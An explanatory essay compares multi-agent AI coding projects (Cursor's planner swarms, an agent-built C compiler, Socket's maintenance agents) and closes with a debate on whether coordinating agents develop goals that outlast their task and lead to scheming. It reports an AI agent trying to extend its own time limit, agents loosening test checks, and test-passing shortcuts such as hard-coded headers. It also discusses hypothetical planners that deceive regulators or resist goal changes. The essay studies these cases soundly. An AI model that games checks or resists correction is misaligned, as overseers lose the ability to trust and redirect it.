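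The third change was to give merge conflicts to a neutral agent. Lin had removed the integrator in January, reasoning that workers could handle conflicts themselves. By July, Lin had concluded that they handled them badly, usually by overwriting the other agent's change or giving up their own. Unlike the integrator, the neutral agent steps in only when there is a conflict, so most changes don't have to wait for it.

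Lin had removed the judge earlier, but also brought back independent review. Some reviewers read everything a worker did, while others see only its result or only the code as a whole. They can also run on different models. Two reviewers with the same information and the same model will probably miss the same mistakes, so reviewers that differ in both should catch more. Lin suspects this review was a major reason for the new system's quality.

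Several smaller changes dealt with habits that no single planner could control. Many agents would each add a few lines to the same file until it became huge. Workers can now flag such a file, and the system blocks further changes to it while another agent splits it up. Agents had also learned to leave central code alone even when it needed to change. They may now make breaking changes to it if they leave a comment explaining why. When other parts of the program then fail to compile, the agents responsible for them find the comment and adapt their code.

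Finally, the agents maintain a folder called the Field Guide, and the scaffold shows its main page to every new agent. The agents decide what goes into it, within a line limit. Lin recommends recording surprises, because a new agent already knows what the model learned in training but not what earlier agents discovered about the project.

Lin made all of these changes together, along with a new system for storing code, and did not remove them one at a time, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. But the sharp drop in conflicts and duplicated packages suggests that clearer ownership and better merging worked, since they were aimed at those problems.

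### How much the planner's model matters

Different combinations of models reached similar scores at very different prices. Using GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565, while using Opus 4.8 as the planner and Composer 2.5 for the workers cost $1,339. In the cheaper setup, the workers cost $411 in total, and Opus 4.8 accounted for about two thirds of the bill even though it produced only a small share of the text.

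Lin concludes that a large project needs a top model at only a few moments, mainly to divide the work or settle the design. The results are compatible with this, but Cursor never tried a weak planner with strong workers. When Kim and colleagues tried that on web searches, it beat a strong planner with weak workers. A strong planner may matter more on a large program, where a bad early decision affects everything built on it, but the SQLite runs don't test this.

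Fable 5, the more expensive planner, didn't save money either. It used far fewer planning tokens than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's workers, and the run cost $2,234, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

### Reasons for caution

Cursor makes money when customers run many agents, so it has an interest in showing that large teams work. It also had an interest in some of the models. The Decoder reports that SpaceX, which makes Grok, recently bought Cursor's parent company, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. The scoring is less open to bias than the browser demonstrations were, because it uses a public test from the SQLite project. But no outside group has repeated the comparison, and Lin reports only one run of each system with each combination of models.

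The old system may also have been a poor match for newer models, since Lin had developed it mainly with GPT-5.2. When Lin tried GPT-5.6 Sol for the SQLite experiment, it took emphasized instructions too literally and went into runaway loops, so Lin used GPT-5.5 instead. The wording of the old instructions may have caused some of the trouble with Grok 4.5 too, and a few changes might have fixed that part.

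The most important missing comparison is with a single agent. Lin also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", at a cost of $5,153 and $20,057, but graded the results only informally. "On their own" could mean either one agent or a team that used the same model in every role. Lin expects both models would do well.

Lin argues that single agents drift because they have to remember the overall goal while working on details. Separating the roles keeps a planner's context window from filling up with code and a worker's from filling up with plans. Lin thinks this separation explains more of the system's success than the number of agents working in parallel. A carefully graded single-agent run would have been the natural test of that theory.

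### A browser built one task at a time

A later project suggests what a single agent can do with a better model. In October 2026, the programmer Senko Rašić asked Claude to build a browser and let it make all the technical decisions. Rašić (2026) writes in *AI is building me a web browser* that Claude at first ran many subagents in parallel. They edited the same files and spent much of their time resolving conflicts, and the project seemed about to collapse.

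Rašić's solution was the opposite of Cursor's. Claude now finishes and tests one feature before it starts the next, with only one agent working at a time. The main agent, which runs on Opus 5.5, still hands smaller jobs to subagents, partly to keep its own context window clear.

After seven weeks, the browser had about 400,000 lines of code and its own JavaScript engine, and Rašić was using it to read websites. On a BBC page, all 2,745 items were within two pixels of where Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, puts them. Rašić's browser still struggles with complicated web applications. He has never read the code, so nobody has checked its quality the way critics checked Cursor's.

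Rašić used a much newer model than Lin had in January and did not mind waiting, so the two projects don't show which arrangement is better. They do show that building a browser no longer requires a tree of planners, though a team of planners may still finish sooner.

Both projects relied on someone outside the agents to choose the goal. Rašić lists websites that the browser should handle, and Claude uses the list to decide what to work on next. Comparing its results with Chromium's gives Claude a good automatic check for each page.

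### Dividing, replanning and remembering

Cursor's results support dividing the work more strongly than the other two properties of a coordinator. The equal agents avoided large tasks, which teams with planners took on. In the SQLite runs, agents collided far less after planners divided the decisions as well as the tasks. Rašić's project limits this conclusion because doing tasks one after another also prevents collisions, which is an option when speed doesn't matter.

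The browser project is also fairly good evidence for goal-directed coordination, meaning coordination that changes the plan as obstacles appear. Lin abandoned the design in which a planner wrote everything down in advance, because agents couldn't correct a mistake until the next round. In later versions, planners could respond to each handoff. But their goal came from Lin's instructions, and they kept to it even when it was a bad one. The experiments didn't require planners to want a good browser for its own sake.

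The results are mixed on whether to keep one agent running for a long time. A root planner stays responsible for its project throughout a run and receives handoffs to the end, which is probably useful. But the design with a long-running executor failed, and Lin needed fresh starts, summaries and rewritten notes to keep agents on course. Cursor has never compared a planner that keeps its conversation with a series of new planners that read the same files.

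Cursor's current product combines both approaches. In *Introducing Projects* (September 2026), Lindh describes a coordinator that writes no code, directs other agents and keeps track of a project for months. A person oversees it by chatting with it. Much of its memory is in files that all the project's agents share. These files include what the agents have learned about the code and how the user likes to work.

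In November, Cursor began letting several people share a project, each with their own coordinator. Khandelwal's *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer* describes an engineer who took over urgent faults from a colleague. The engineer's coordinator already had information on the unresolved problems and the work under way, so it could continue from there. This is one company's account of its own product, but if the example is typical, a project can change coordinators partway through without starting over.

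## How far can agents get with no coordinator?

Cursor's first team of equal agents stayed busy without getting much done, so Lin put planners in charge. In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which equal agents did much better. Over two weeks, 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The researcher Nicholas Carlini set up the project, but no agent directed the others.

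### A loop and a folder of claimed tasks

The scaffold is built around a loop a few lines long, which Carlini includes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The loop starts a Claude session with a fixed prompt, waits for the session to end, and starts another. The prompt contains a description of the compiler and instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of the work, figure out what to do next, and keep going until the result is perfect. The loop repeats indefinitely, although one Claude instance accidentally stopped its own loop by shutting down the program running it.

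Each agent has its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it writes a small text file into a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement.txt". The agents exchange their work through Git, a program that tracks changes to code from many contributors. If two agents claim the same task, Git accepts the first claim and the second agent has to pick another task. An agent that finishes a task merges the others' changes with its own, uploads the result and deletes its claim. The loop then starts a new session with no memory of earlier ones.

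Because agents had to work out in each session where the project stood, Carlini told them to keep detailed progress files and update them often. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. Carlini gave the agents no other way to communicate and no process for managing the overall goal. Agents usually took on the "next most obvious" problem.

A few agents had standing jobs, but none of them gave orders. One combined duplicated code, since models often rewrite functions that already exist. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the programs it produced, the overall design, and the documentation.

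The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. Working without internet access, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code. They generated 140 million tokens, or about 70,000 per session, so each instance did only a tiny part of the work.

### Stuck on the Linux kernel

Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the agents' environment. Long test reports would have filled the context windows, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Claude also can't keep track of time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken anything. Different agents got different samples, so together they covered the whole set.

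At first, the work was easy to divide because there were hundreds of failing tests and each agent could fix a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program.

Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than a single agent.

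Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's share of the files was fine. If it failed, the test program could give some of those files back to GCC and try again. For example, if the kernel breaks when Claude's compiler handles 400 files but works once GCC takes over 200 of them, the fault involves something in those 200, and the search can continue there. Each agent started from a different random selection, so they found different bugs. Later they also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

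The agents could probably have thought of this themselves, because repeatedly halving the search area is a standard way to find a bug. But each session was working on the bug in front of it, and no agent had the job of noticing that all 16 were stuck. Carlini found a new way to divide the work, as a good planner would have. This took one intervention, and a planner would not have needed to stay in charge afterward.

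Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini stepped in again and added automatic checks that blocked such changes. Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the page that accompanies the code, says in its one human-written paragraph that a person guided the work by writing tests but never debugged with Claude or commented on the quality of its code.

### A compiler that passes its tests

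The compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites for C compilers and can build the game Doom. The model mattered a great deal. With the previous version, Opus 4.5, Carlini's compiler passed large test suites but could not build any large real program.

In February, Carlini listed these remaining defects:

- On ordinary PCs, Linux starts with a small piece of 16-bit code that has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's version took more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for this step.
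- The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The demonstration used GCC's.
- The compiler could not build every project.
- The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.
- The Rust code was reasonable but far below an expert's standard.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these, but the fixes often broke something else. A later version has its own working assembler and linker and has built over 150 more projects. Anthropic still recommends against using it, because nobody has checked the code for correctness.

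Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) and compared the code to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. The first major change to the code laid out almost the whole basic structure, which is the one university courses teach. Lattner was impressed that the agents kept such a large system coherent but found nothing new in it.

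Lattner also thinks that several design choices served to pass the tests rather than to solve the general problem. skybrian-links' *The Claude C compiler* (2026) reproduces the examples, which include a toy code generator, a parser that recovers poorly from errors, and hard-coded header contents. Header files describe what the system's libraries offer to C programs, so a compiler with some of this information built in can handle the programs it was tested on and still fail on others. Lattner considers this the biggest problem.

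Shape of Code (2026), a software engineering blog, also found that the compiler handled rare features of C well but accepted many programs it should have rejected, such as ones that define two functions with the same name in the same scope. It attributes this to Claude's training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles. The tests may also have contributed, because the open-source projects in them were working programs. Agents that choose work by looking for failing tests have no reason to add an error message that no test requires.

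### Why claiming tasks worked here and failed at Cursor

Cursor's agents, which had equal status, also claimed tasks through a file but got much worse results. Nobody has compared the two projects directly, so the explanations here are inferences.

Differences in locking explain part of the gap. Cursor's agents shared a single file, so a forgotten lock on it held up every agent. Carlini's agents wrote a separate file for each task, so a forgotten claim blocked only that task. But locking doesn't explain why Cursor's agents still avoided difficult tasks after Lin removed the locks.

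The kind of task probably explains more. Carlini's agents also preferred obvious problems, but when hundreds of independent tests are failing, fixing the obvious problems gradually produces a compiler. With a browser, agents can make small, safe changes for weeks without building the part that runs JavaScript. An agent fixing a failing test also knows its task is done when the test passes. Lin doesn't mention a comparable set of tests for the equal agents.

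The agents also had a standard design to follow. Lin writes that the right way to divide a large project isn't obvious at the start, so Cursor first let its agents decide as they went. For a C compiler, textbooks already describe most of the division. Once the first session had followed it, later sessions could see from the code where a new piece belonged.

Carlini kept the agents equal and changed their environment whenever they got stuck. Lin gave Cursor's agents more instructions and a tool for waiting on another agent's work. They rarely used the tool, and Lin then reorganized the team. Better tests might have gotten Cursor's equal agents unstuck too. The two projects also used different models, which could explain some of the difference in results.

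Claiming tasks through Git may not work for much larger teams. Cursor found Git's own locks unworkable with hundreds of agents and built a replacement. The compiler's whole history contains 3,982 commits, about as many as Cursor's browser agents made in four hours at their peak rate.

### Thirty agents on a timer

Carlini supplied the compiler agents with most of their tests. At the security company Socket, agents with no orchestrator found most of their own work. *Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) describes about 30 agents that maintained one of the company's tools for 15 days. The tool repairs security flaws in third-party code that other programs depend on.

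Each agent has a standing objective, such as finding bugs or speeding up the tests. When a timer starts it, the agent reads the project's page on GitHub, does one limited job, and exits. Its only memory between runs is that page, where agents report problems, propose changes and review each other's proposals.

The agents filed 95% of the 704 new problem reports, and their fixes closed 450 of them. Merged changes rose from about two a day to 35. At least 25 of the fixes (5.6%) were wrong. The bug-hunting agents filed most of the reports that exposed them, usually within a day, but seven wrong fixes reached users uncorrected.

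When agents write both the to-do list and the tests, the number of fixes made or tests passed is a poor measure of progress, because the agents could report trivial bugs or weaken the tests. The agents wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the project's automatic checks, and seven of those loosened the checks. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign that agents did this to cheat.

People were supposed to guard against such problems. A second person approved 534 of 541 merged changes, but one reviewer approved 502 of them without ever asking for a revision, so the review may have caught very little. People also controlled the agents' instructions, and the maintainer made all 16 changes to them. Jiang and Lysenko expect the arrangement to suit small changes that can wait an hour, and think more closely connected work may need planners.

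### A shared queue in place of a main agent

Neither project compared its team with one that had a leader. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison, with the same models and tasks for both teams. Its system, DeLM, gives two or four agents a queue of tasks and a shared log. Any agent can take a task from the queue or add one. Agents use the log to record facts they have established, approaches that failed and finished pieces of code. Each agent can also see what the others are working on.

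The researchers picked ten long tasks from each of two programming tests. The table shows average success rates for a single agent, a main agent that could direct subagents, and two agents using DeLM.

| Test and model | Single agent | Main agent with subagents | DeLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 71.7% | 85.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
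| DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra | 88.3% | 90.0% | 98.3% |
| DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7% | 50.0% | 88.3% |

With Opus 5.5, DeLM finished the Terminal-Bench tasks in 65 minutes on average, compared with 131 for a single agent and 139 for a main agent with subagents. In one task, the main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents.

Two agents were faster than one only because they coordinated well. Mao and colleagues removed the shared log, each agent's view of what the other was doing, and the early sharing of partial results, one at a time. Each time, the pair slowed to roughly the speed of a single agent.

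Some of these averages are uncertain by more than ten points, because they come from ten tasks with three runs of each. The score of 50% also reflects a fault in the scaffold, which shut down subagents that the main agent was still waiting for. DeLM does have a little central planning, because the first agent to start divides up the work.

More importantly, every DeLM agent keeps the whole task in its own conversation throughout and hands in its own complete solution. The experiment is good evidence that a team can work without a single leader for about an hour. It doesn't show that a team can work without persistence or goal-directedness, because each agent had both.

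### A million steps without a mistake

A system built by Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin goes to the opposite extreme by having each instance carry out one step and then stop. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

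A model that gets 99% of moves right would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is effectively zero.

Each instance receives the rules, a strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, but no record of the other million moves. It returns the next move and the resulting positions, which the scaffold passes to the next instance.

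To catch mistakes, several instances work on the same move independently, and the scaffold accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. If *k* is 3 and the first three answers agree, that answer is accepted. If one of them differs, the leading answer is one vote ahead and needs at least two more votes.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer. Take any series of votes in which the right answer wins, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa. This gives a series in which the wrong answer wins. The two series differ in probability only because of the winner's *k* extra votes, each of which is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to be right as wrong. The wrong answer's odds of winning are therefore ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ, which gives

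chance of a correct step = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The chance of getting through *s* steps without an error is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of *s*. If a single vote is 99% accurate, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 99, so requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes an error about 99 times rarer.

| Lead needed (*k*) | Odds against an error at one step | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of no error |
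|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | Effectively zero |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task 90 times as long would need a lead about one vote larger.

The calculation assumes that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Meyerson and colleagues treat this as the worst case, because scattered wrong answers rarely get enough votes to win. The calculation also assumes that every step is equally hard and that instances make mistakes independently. The last assumption is the riskiest, because if a step misleads most instances in the same way, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win.

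The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with a required lead of three votes. About one in a thousand of its short answers was wrong, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success. The scaffold threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One step took 18 votes because several instances read the list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

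Every prompt gave the instance the strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the instance moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to study how well models carry out a plan separately from how well they think of one. They acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle.

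Nothing unexpected can happen in the Towers of Hanoi either, so the plan never needs to change. The result shows that a very long task can be completed without any instance persisting through it, but it doesn't test the case for a goal-directed coordinator, which rests on unforeseen obstacles.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers let instances propose and vote on ways to break up a multiplication problem. The system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Here the models themselves decided how to divide the work, though there are well-known ways to divide multiplication problems.

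### What takes a coordinator's place

In the three projects where instances were short-lived, other things did a coordinator's jobs and checked the results.

| Job | Compiler | Socket's tool | Towers of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Separate failing tests, then Carlini's method using GCC | Problem reports, mostly from agents | One move per instance |
| Assigning it | Files that claim tasks | Timers and standing objectives | The scaffold |
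| Checking it | Tests | Tests, other agents and people | Voting |
| Deciding when to stop | Carlini | Nobody, since maintenance continues | The scaffold, after a fixed number of moves |

These substitutes work poorly when parts of a task interfere with each other and no agent knows about more than one part. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues studied this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), using pairs of requests for the same program. For example, one programmer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants an option to sort it in reverse. Either change works alone, but both alter the same line of code, so someone has to write a version that does both.

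The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests. In the last column, the two pieces of code were on different lines but had to work together, for instance by using the same format for data passed between them.

| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Requests that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent handles both | 62% | 86% |
| An orchestrator gives each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
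| The second agent starts after the first has finished | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work at once and can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Good tests did not solve the problem. When each of the two unaware agents had the tests for its own request, they satisfied both conflicting requests only 38% of the time. A single agent with both sets of tests did so 98% of the time. The compiler agents could rely on tests because they all had the same ones, which covered the whole compiler.

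The orchestrator helped a great deal, probably because it had read both requests rather than because it was in charge. Two agents working at the same time reached 56% when they saw each other's requests and could exchange messages. Taking turns worked almost as well without a coordinator, since the second agent could read the first one's code, but Mediratta and colleagues point out that this becomes impractical when hundreds of programmers are waiting. Messages alone did little, because agents read them too late or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out.

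The substitutes are also unavailable when nobody can say in advance what a correct result looks like. Lattner notes that there is no test suite for an idea that doesn't exist yet. The agents that spent days on open research questions did much better when an automatic score could rank their attempts. Voting has the same limit because it depends on independent instances reaching the same correct answer. Instances that each propose a research question will rarely propose the same one, and if they do, it may just be the most obvious question.

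## Must a coordinator have goals that outlast its task?

When no test suite or vote can identify a correct result, some model or person has to keep judging the work and changing the plan. The argument about scheming holds that a model doing this will tend to have goals that extend beyond its training episode. Most of the debate about this claim took place between 2019 and 2023, before anyone could watch a group of agents work for a week. The coding projects of 2026 and the first models that companies have trained specifically to direct other agents allow a partial test of it.

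### Wanting as steering past obstacles

People had often observed that language models were bad at long tasks and that they did not seem to want anything. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that these two observations were more or less the same fact.

Soares uses "want" to describe a pattern of behavior and makes no claim about feelings. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The word doesn't fit an ordinary blender, but it would begin to fit one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks involve many surprises, and a system that switches to a new target after each setback will rarely finish what it started. Success at long tasks therefore requires wanting in this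 sense, a connection that Soares says feels almost tautological.

The definition doesn't specify which obstacles count. Soares says a chess program wants things a little, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays. A critic answered that the program does nothing if someone tips over the board. Agents built on language models also overcome some obstacles and not others. The first AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit, while the AppWorld supervisor gave up over a wrong username. The obstacles that matter for scheming are people who try to correct, retrain or shut down a model. A model's skill at fixing compiler bugs doesn't show how it would treat those people.

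Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system may want a different outcome from the one its developers trained it to produce. Natural selection favored early humans who left many descendants, and this produced desires for food, warmth and admiration. Humans later invented contraception, which lets them satisfy some of those desires without leaving descendants. An AI trained on long tasks might likewise acquire a mix of aims that matched its training goal only during training. It might also become very good at removing obstacles, which would include anyone who tried to switch it off.

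The 2026 coding projects fit the first claim. By Soares's definition, Cursor's planners and workers together wanted a browser, since they kept returning to it for a week despite broken code and conflicting changes. The projects give no sign of the second claim. When Lin rewrote the instructions between runs, the agents followed the new ones, even where they were flawed. This is only weak evidence against it, because agents writing a browser have few chances to reveal a hidden aim.

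### Changing the goal by changing the prompt

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares had conflated two kinds of wanting. Suppose a model can say which action would most increase a company's profit, revises its advice whenever something goes wrong, and gives equally good advice when asked how to reduce the company's emissions. Under Soares's test, the model would count as wanting whichever of these goals the prompt's writer chose. Arguments about AI risk depend on a want that people can't set or test, and a model that pursues whatever goal is in its prompt may not have a want of that kind.

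Soares had addressed part of this in an earlier comment, arguing that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to write out a complete plan. A model that only gives advice can therefore help with a long task either by proposing a plan that involves running a reasoning system as events unfold, or by advising people again after every surprise. Either way, a model guides the work, and people have to be able to trust it. This seems right, but a model can be untrustworthy without having a long-term project of its own, and it can advise on someone else's without having a stake in the outcome. Another participant in the debate compared such a model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long run. The manager can redirect the employee every morning, provided the employee's reports are honest.

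Christiano does expect stronger models to want things in a more worrying sense, but for a different reason. A model that earns high reward in a wide range of situations may come to want reward itself, or something that reliably accompanied reward during training. On this view, the risk grows with general competence, not specifically with the ability to do long tasks. If he is right, people should examine every new model, even one that only does short jobs, whereas Soares's view is a reason to watch for trouble as projects get longer.

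Some debaters came closer to agreeing than these positions suggest. One, who largely agreed with Soares, said that models with suitable prompts and scaffolds already want things, and that this is fairly safe while people choose the goal and can read the model's reasoning. One of Christiano's allies conceded that the case for safety depends on how developers build the agents. It would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability to pursue goals came from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to the rewards its actions earn. In 2023, coordinators built that way were mostly hypothetical.

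### Can a system want what none of its instances wants?

Christiano's reply concerns a single model answering questions. A commenter who tried to reconstruct the opposing case suggested that, although one instance reads a prompt, responds and stops, the scaffold, the files and the whole succession of instances can together be seen as an agent that returns to the same target for weeks. Competition might strengthen this larger agent, because a system that removes more obstacles by itself solves harder problems faster. In principle, it could become dangerous even if no neural network inside it had goals about the outside world. The commenter personally expected strong forces to prevent this.

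Carlini's compiler project shows both the appeal of this idea and its limits. Its loop of short sessions kept work on a compiler going for two weeks. But the loop is ordinary code, with no means of resisting if Carlini had decided to end the project early. Some instance would have had to notice the decision and act against it, perhaps because it took too literally its instruction to continue until the compiler was perfect. The resistance would then depend on how that one instance read its instructions, and another instance might read them differently.

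A system-level goal can still do harm without resistance or deceit. If the written goal is bad, obedient instances will pursue it anyway, one after another. Scheming is a narrower danger because it depends on behavior in training. The loop and its files were never trained, so only the model whose instances run inside the loop could scheme.

### Bounded services under human direction

Drexler would avoid the problem by never giving one agent the whole job. In his 2019 model, the basic unit is a service, which delivers a limited result with limited resources in limited time. Some services can create new ones, so together they can come to cover almost any task. Having power next year would not help a translation service, because its job ends when the translation is done. Drexler also argues that a system made of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent with a single goal. For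 example, a company can have one department that proposes projects and another that rejects most of them.

In 2023, Drexler adapted the idea to language models under the name "open agency". People supply the goal as a prompt, and models respond with several different plans. Other models compare and criticize the plans, and people choose one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while monitors report what needs revising. The same highly capable model could fill every role, so dividing the labor does not require weak models. Drexler accepts a single agent for narrow tasks such as driving a car, but thinks the divided arrangement is better for building a factory or developing a drug.

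Planning is the hardest role to confine. In an online discussion of Drexler's 2019 report, the writer Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. Even if the service were bounded in time and computing power, it might return a plan that would wipe out humanity, with steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. Someone in a hurry could also remove the part of the service that explains plans to people and send its output straight to machines. The services together would then amount to the open-ended agent that Drexler hoped to do without.

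Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarized the report, answered that the dangerous aims would then sit "one level up", in the plan, and that the service that wrote the plan would have no stake in carrying it out. Shah thought this made the problem easier to handle, because people can read a plan and can ask for one based on a sensible reading of the goal, but could not fully explain why. Shah also disagreed with Drexler about competition and expected a unified agent to outperform a collection of services once somebody could build such an agent. Dai and Shah eventually agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

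The planner in Dai's example has no goals of its own, yet it could write "mislead the regulator" during a ten-minute run simply because plans with that line score higher. A short run and a narrow role therefore don't make a planner's output safe, though they do put the output in a document that somebody can check before anyone acts on it.

How much that helps depends on whether anyone checks. Cursor's planners wrote their tasks in words, but nobody approved them while the agents ran. Socket's human reviewers approved nearly every change. Engineers have adopted much of the division of labor Drexler proposed, but less of the human choice among plans he proposed with it.

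Planning may not need an open-ended agent. The analysts in AutoScientists started a new session each time they planned, and worked from a shared record. But their task had a numerical score, and curing cancer would involve far more decisions that no score can guide.

### A month-long episode and a year's profit

Soares, Christiano and Drexler mostly discuss what an agent does while it works. Carlsmith asks what training would have to reward for a model to acquire a goal that extends beyond its training episode, and distinguishes two cases.

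In the first, the episodes are long. Suppose an episode lasts a calendar month, so that training penalizes an action on the first of the month if it leads to bad results on the thirtieth. A model trained this way learns to take the whole month into account. It could behave much like a schemer even without any goal beyond that month. If its only goal were reward within the episode, it would have a reason to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process, as long as the attempt would bring that reward before the month ended.

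But a month is still a limited period. Carlsmith compares this with an extreme case, a model that cares about distant galaxies in the year five trillion. No training process on Earth can penalize a model for neglecting those galaxies, because nothing that happens to them can affect the weights. If the model gave up reward this month to benefit them, training would discourage that. This holds whether an episode lasts five minutes or a year.

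Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long episodes will have had more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and will predict them better, which would help it act on a long-term goal if one appeared. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that such a model is more likely to extend its concern to the indefinite future, but admits that he can't justify it. One possible justification is that training favors simple goals, but he doubts that "five minutes" is a simpler limit than "a month".

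In the second case, a customer wants a model to maximize a company's profit over the next year. Training on year-long episodes would take far too long, so developers could instead reward the model for short stretches of work, based on how likely it seems that the work will raise the year's profit. If this succeeded, the developers would have deliberately given the model a beyond-episode goal, because it would aim to raise profit over the full year even though no reward ever depended on the actual result.

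The method could also fail by teaching the model to please whoever grades the short stretches. Christiano's ally in the 2023 debate discussed a similar scheme, in which a person rates each hour of an AI's work by how well it serves a six-month objective. He thought the AI was much more likely to learn to please the rater than to care about the objective itself. Such a model would make a poor manager, but it would have no goal that lasted beyond the grade.

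Carlsmith worries more about the method half succeeding. A grader can judge that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years and still miss the harm the plan will do to other people. A reward based on what actually happened over those three years could account for that harm. Training based only on the prediction can't distinguish well between a model whose goal is honest success and one whose goal is success by any means. It may also fail to show whether the model has learned the honesty that the developers were relying on to prevent scheming.

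Developers can also get a year's work out of models by training them on ordinary short tasks and then assembling them into an agent with a scaffold, files and instructions. Most of the coding teams of 2026 resemble this. Carlsmith's definition of schemers excludes these assembled agents. Training doesn't depend on whether the assembled agent reaches its long-term goal, so training didn't put that goal into the weights, and the agent isn't faking good behavior to protect the goal from training. Carlsmith adds that assembled agents may still do many of the things that make schemers dangerous.

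### A planner that reads its goal from a file

Suppose the planner for the three-week online game project is made this way. Its developers trained the underlying model on programming jobs of an hour or less. Each morning the scaffold starts a new planner, which reads a file containing the goal, "Launch the game by June 21", and some progress notes. It hands out tasks until evening and then shuts down.

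The goal in the file extends far beyond a one-hour episode, but it doesn't outlast the task, and it doesn't need to be in the weights. The project's success or failure changes no weights, so launching the game can't reinforce a desire to launch games. If the customer replaces the text with "Close the project and refund the players", the next planner should do that. If it kept working toward a launch, and nothing else in its files explained why, that aim would have to come from the model itself. Replacing the goal is therefore a simple test of where it comes from, although a model hiding a long-term aim might comply until it had a good opportunity to pursue that aim.

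Fresh starts erase the context window, including any attachment to a failing approach, but they don't change the model's weights. If training had given the model a hidden aim, every new planner would start with it, and the planners could cooperate toward it without remembering one another. Replacing planners every day thus keeps one planner's accumulated commitments from running the whole project, but it doesn't protect against a goal they all share.

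A smaller problem is that planners who can edit the file may change the request without meaning to. Monday's "Launch by June 21" may become "Launch by June 21 whatever it takes" by the second week. The customer can prevent this by keeping the original request where only people can alter it. Drexler likewise recommends that any memory shared between short tasks be readable enough for people to audit.

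But if the company later trains the model on how the three-week project turned out, and uses that result to reward or penalize what the planners did on the first morning, the project becomes a three-week episode, however many planners took part.

Cursor already trains one of its coding models across such breaks. Schmid (2026), in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*, explains that when Composer 2 fills its context window, it writes a summary and continues from that. The final reward applies to every part of the chain, so training favors summaries that keep the details the model needs later. Composer 2 writes code and doesn't direct other agents, but the same method could train a planner to write good notes for its replacement. A training episode would then span the whole chain, and fresh starts would not shorten it.

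### Teaching a coordinator by results

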